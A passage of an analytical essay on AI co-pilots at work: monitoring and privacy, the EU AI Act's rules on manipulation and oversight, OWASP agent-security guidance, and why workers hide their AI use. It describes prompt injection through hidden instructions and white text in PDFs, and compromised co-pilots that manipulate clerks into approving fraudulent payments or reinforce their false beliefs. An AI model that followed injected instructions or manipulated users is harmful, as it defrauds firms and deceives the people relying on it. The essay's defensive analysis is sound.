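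Employers still have good reasons to keep records. If the IT department discovers that a hidden instruction has been altering the co-pilot's summaries for a month, nobody can tell without logs which payments relied on those summaries. The firm can't count on workers to notice the problem either, since Li and colleagues found that most people missed attacks that came through a compromised assistant. Palma, in *The cybersecurity paradox*, recommends continuous monitoring and audit trails that link each outcome to a particular exchange between a person and an agent. Palma runs KnowBe4, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound. Employers also have to check the quality of work and meet legal duties to keep records.

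Workers have good reasons to object to managers reading their conversations with a co-pilot. A clerk might want to ask whether a payment to an official's relative could be a bribe. If the manager who ordered the payment can read the question, the clerk is safer not asking it, and the firm loses an early warning. Monitoring could also make the co-pilot less useful, because it can correct a clerk's false belief only if the clerk says something that reveals it, and people who expect their remarks to be used in an appraisal will probably reveal less.

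Some proposed defences need even more data. Beg (2026), in *The human firewall*, wants organisations to use behaviour analytics and sketches a computer model of how they might detect "behavioral drift" in people's dealings with AI. To notice such drift, a firm would need a record of how each person normally behaves. Beg says the model is illustrative and has not been validated or calibrated against real data, so at present the loss of privacy is easier to foresee than the benefit.

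A firm could keep a narrower record of what the co-pilot read, what it recommended and what the clerk approved, and delete the co-pilot's guesses about the clerk once the payment is complete. That would be enough to trace most tampering, but it would not show an auditor that a compromised co-pilot had identified one of the clerk's false beliefs and reinforced it. A firm that wants this evidence could have someone outside the clerk's line of management keep the guesses and open them only after an incident.

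### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, on a schedule the EU changed in July 2026. The table covers the parts most relevant to workplace assistants.

| Provision | Starts to apply | Does it cover the clerk's co-pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work (Article 5) | February 2025 | Yes, if it uses biometric data |
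| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Yes |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it is high-risk |
| Duty to inform workers (Article 26) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it is high-risk |

The ban on manipulation applies when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
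2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An employer whose co-pilot deceived staff about their legal rights, causing them to give up months of overtime pay, would probably break this rule. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor that secretly steered clerks towards a slightly more expensive payment service might not break the rule, because the harm may not count as significant. The rule adds little protection against a fraudster who hides white text in a PDF, because fraud is already a crime.

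It will often be hard to prove that workers would otherwise have decided differently, because people rarely notice this kind of influence. An investigator could use the method of the Greenfields trial, switching off the suspect instruction for a randomly chosen half of the staff and comparing the two halves' decisions. The comparison would not show which individuals the assistant had swayed, but the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour.

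The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 read the ban on inferring emotions at work in the same way. A co-pilot that inferred from the clerk's voice that the clerk was anxious would therefore be illegal. The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but preventing fraud would not qualify, because the guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health. A co-pilot that inferred the same anxiety from the wording of the clerk's messages would probably fall outside the ban, as would one that detected tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

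Neither ban stops a firm from recording what the clerk believes or when the clerk's checks become careless, but data protection law places some limits on this. Under the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, a firm needs a lawful basis for holding such information and cannot freely reuse security data for appraisals. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) also points employers to the GDPR's Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. Article 22 matters if software disciplines the clerk automatically, but has little bearing on a co-pilot whose advice the clerk accepts.

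### Oversight rules that start in 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment kept the older bans but delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses including employment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws.

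Article 14 deals with deference more directly than any other part of the Act. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. But awareness is a modest goal, since the physicians studied by Qazi, Ali and colleagues had training in AI and still followed its mistakes.

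The Act's list of high-risk uses at work includes hiring, promotion, dismissal, some ways of allocating tasks, and the monitoring and evaluation of staff. Checking supplier payments is not on the list, but Seyfarth's *Workplace AI* warns that a generally low-risk tool may become high-risk when a firm uses it to influence hiring, work allocation or performance decisions.

Oddly, this means that if the firm uses the co-pilot to rate its clerks, the manager who reads the ratings benefits from a system designed to limit over-reliance. If the firm uses the same co-pilot only for payments, a clerk who relies on it to approve a payment of €50,000 does not get that benefit.

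The duty to inform workers also covers only high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at the workplace. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act contains no such duty for lower-risk systems. It also finds it unclear whether the duty is new, because employers have to give the information in accordance with existing EU and national rules where these apply. Those rules may still help the clerk. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that the Act leaves employers' other duties to inform and consult workers intact, and these can cover decisions to introduce AI whatever its risk level.

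The remaining duty for an ordinary co-pilot concerns AI literacy. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Since the amendment, they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The EU made the change because stakeholders considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and because it burdened small firms. A short course on how language models work might satisfy the new wording without making anyone better at spotting a false summary.

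### An honest lean that nobody intended

The Act offers almost no protection against a lean that involves no deception. Its ban on manipulation applies only if the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique and the harm is significant, though the company need not intend that harm. The agent in the Greenfields trial usually chose the same options even with no assigned lean, but it deceived nobody. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure a lean like this in a low-risk assistant or tell the analyst about it.

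Lawmakers could require vendors to publish the leans they find, and employers to reveal any instruction that favours one option. These disclosures would probably help researchers and buyers more than the clerk, since telling investors about the bank's interest did not protect them in the index-fund experiment. Requiring the assistant to present the best case for the other option might help the clerk more. But it would slow many decisions where either option is fine, and it seems hard to justify except in work such as auditing, where the choice affects other people.

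### Security guidance and developers' tests

Security guidance is voluntary, but it covers agents that the Act does not treat as high-risk. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). Its ninth entry is "human-agent trust exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the risk as abusing users' trust and deference to authority to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information.

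PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* gives fraud through an invoice co-pilot as one example, and explains that such fraud is hard to investigate because the person performs the final action. The payment record shows that the clerk approved the new account, but not that the co-pilot persuaded the clerk to approve it.

Both PointGuard AI and SecureFlag, another security vendor, recommend logs that nobody can alter without being noticed. SecureFlag says the logs should contain the user's requests, the agent's recommendations and the exact actions the user approved. It also advises firms to label each recommendation with the source of its data, and to block actions whose data has no trusted source. In the payments office, this would block a change of account based only on the supplier's email until someone had phoned to check. SecureFlag also wants users to have a simple way to report suspicious behaviour,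 and a report could trigger a temporary lockdown.

These controls are sensible against an outsider, but the employer runs them, so they offer little protection against an instruction the employer wrote. The logs would also contain the clerk's question about the bribe.

Some model developers test for manipulation before employers see the product, but they disagree about how to treat it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The addition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on hidden aims also come from Google DeepMind. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle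 the problem through other policies. Anthropic's Greenfields trial measured a less dramatic effect, the influence of an agent that argues honestly.

Developers test what a model can do and how it behaves under the testers' instructions. Those tests can't show the effect of hidden instructions that an employer or vendor adds later, so a firm that wants to know has to test the assistant in the form its staff will use.

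### AI as an occupational-health matter

Occupational health is the branch of medicine that deals with how work affects health. In a 2026 editorial in *Occupational Medicine*, Kaveh Asanati, Advait Sarkar and a co-author argue that the field should treat people's interaction with generative AI as a priority. The co-author summarises the case in *Working Well with AI*, published in the newsletter workandhealth. Many organisations are introducing AI platforms, but few are considering how these will affect their workers' skills. The two main risks are skill decay and uncritical use of AI output, and each may make the other worse.

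The newsletter recommends "stewardship", in which workers brief the AI, monitor it and refine its output while remaining accountable for the result. This is partly to protect workers' health, since unclear roles are known to cause stress as well as leave tasks undone. The newsletter also recommends training in cognitive biases, including how workers' self-confidence affects their trust in AI. But it warns that correcting one bias can create another. A doctor who learns that they order too few tests may start ordering too many. Training against automation bias could likewise make the clerk too suspicious of the AI.

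Nobody has yet shown that generative AI harms office workers' skills over the long term, so the proposal is mainly a precaution. It might still help with the conflict of interest, because occupational-health clinicians have a duty of confidentiality. A nurse who tests a factory worker's hearing can advise the employer to provide ear protection without handing over the results. A firm could likewise show clerks their own scores on tests of unaided judgement and show managers only the office average. Clerks may still distrust a service that the employer pays for. The approach could also make a badly designed co-pilot look like a health problem among its users.

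### Why workers hide their use of AI

Oversight is easier if managers know when AI has shaped a piece of work, but workers have a strong incentive not to tell them. A 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly* by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined how supervisors respond to employees who use AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that supervisors trusted employees' reports 68% of the time when the employees had worked without AI and 24% when they had used it. The supervisors decided without judging the quality of the reports.

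בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר*, describes the six studies, the first two with 392 and 601 participants. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person and could gain or lose real money. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students. The 68% and 24% come from one of the experiments, so the gap may be smaller in an office where a manager has known the clerk for years.

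A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that a clerk who hides the use of AI is trusted 68% of the time if nobody finds out, and never if somebody does. If q is the chance of discovery, hiding it pays whenever

68% × (1 − q) > 24%

which is true for any q below about 65%. In a study of consulting firms by HEC Paris, which HRreview's *Shadow adoption of AI ‘creates accountability challenges’ in consulting firms* describes, 44% of managers suspected AI even when nobody had disclosed it. If every suspicion destroyed all trust, the clerk would still do better by hiding it (38% against 24%). In that study, analysts who concealed their use of AI did tend to receive better evaluations.

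Other research finds the same penalty. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one when someone disclosed using AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, although the work was identical. Even so, about three in four of Atlassian's respondents said they were open about their own use.

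Some distrust may be reasonable, because a report drafted by an assistant is weaker evidence of what its author knows. But penalizing workers who disclose AI use deprives managers of information they need. A clerk who fears the penalty may put the co-pilot's summary into their own words, and the manager will take it for independent confirmation that the account is genuine. If the firm later learns that someone had tampered with the co-pilot, the clerks who relied on it most will have the most reason to keep quiet. Meyers and colleagues also worry about "shadow AI", which is AI use that workers don't disclose. A clerk who switches to a personal chatbot leaves no record in the firm's logs and loses any protections the firm built into its co-pilot.

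TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* covers research which found that workers also face penalties for overriding AI advice, even when they know better. A clerk in a firm that imposes both penalties would do best to follow the co-pilot and not mention it, which would make a compromised assistant especially hard to catch.

The employer's policy seems to affect how much supervisors trust employees who use AI. בליזובסקי reports that supervisors trusted these employees less even when the organisation permitted AI, but that the penalty was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged its use. Tangermann writes that trust falls even where employers encourage AI, but gives no separate figures for those workplaces. A small penalty may remain, and general encouragement could also lead clerks to rely on the co-pilot more.

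A firm could instead make disclosure automatic. The payment software could attach a standard note to every request, stating what the co-pilot had checked and what the clerk had checked by other means. Clerks would then not have to admit to using AI, and the manager could see at once that nobody had phoned the supplier.
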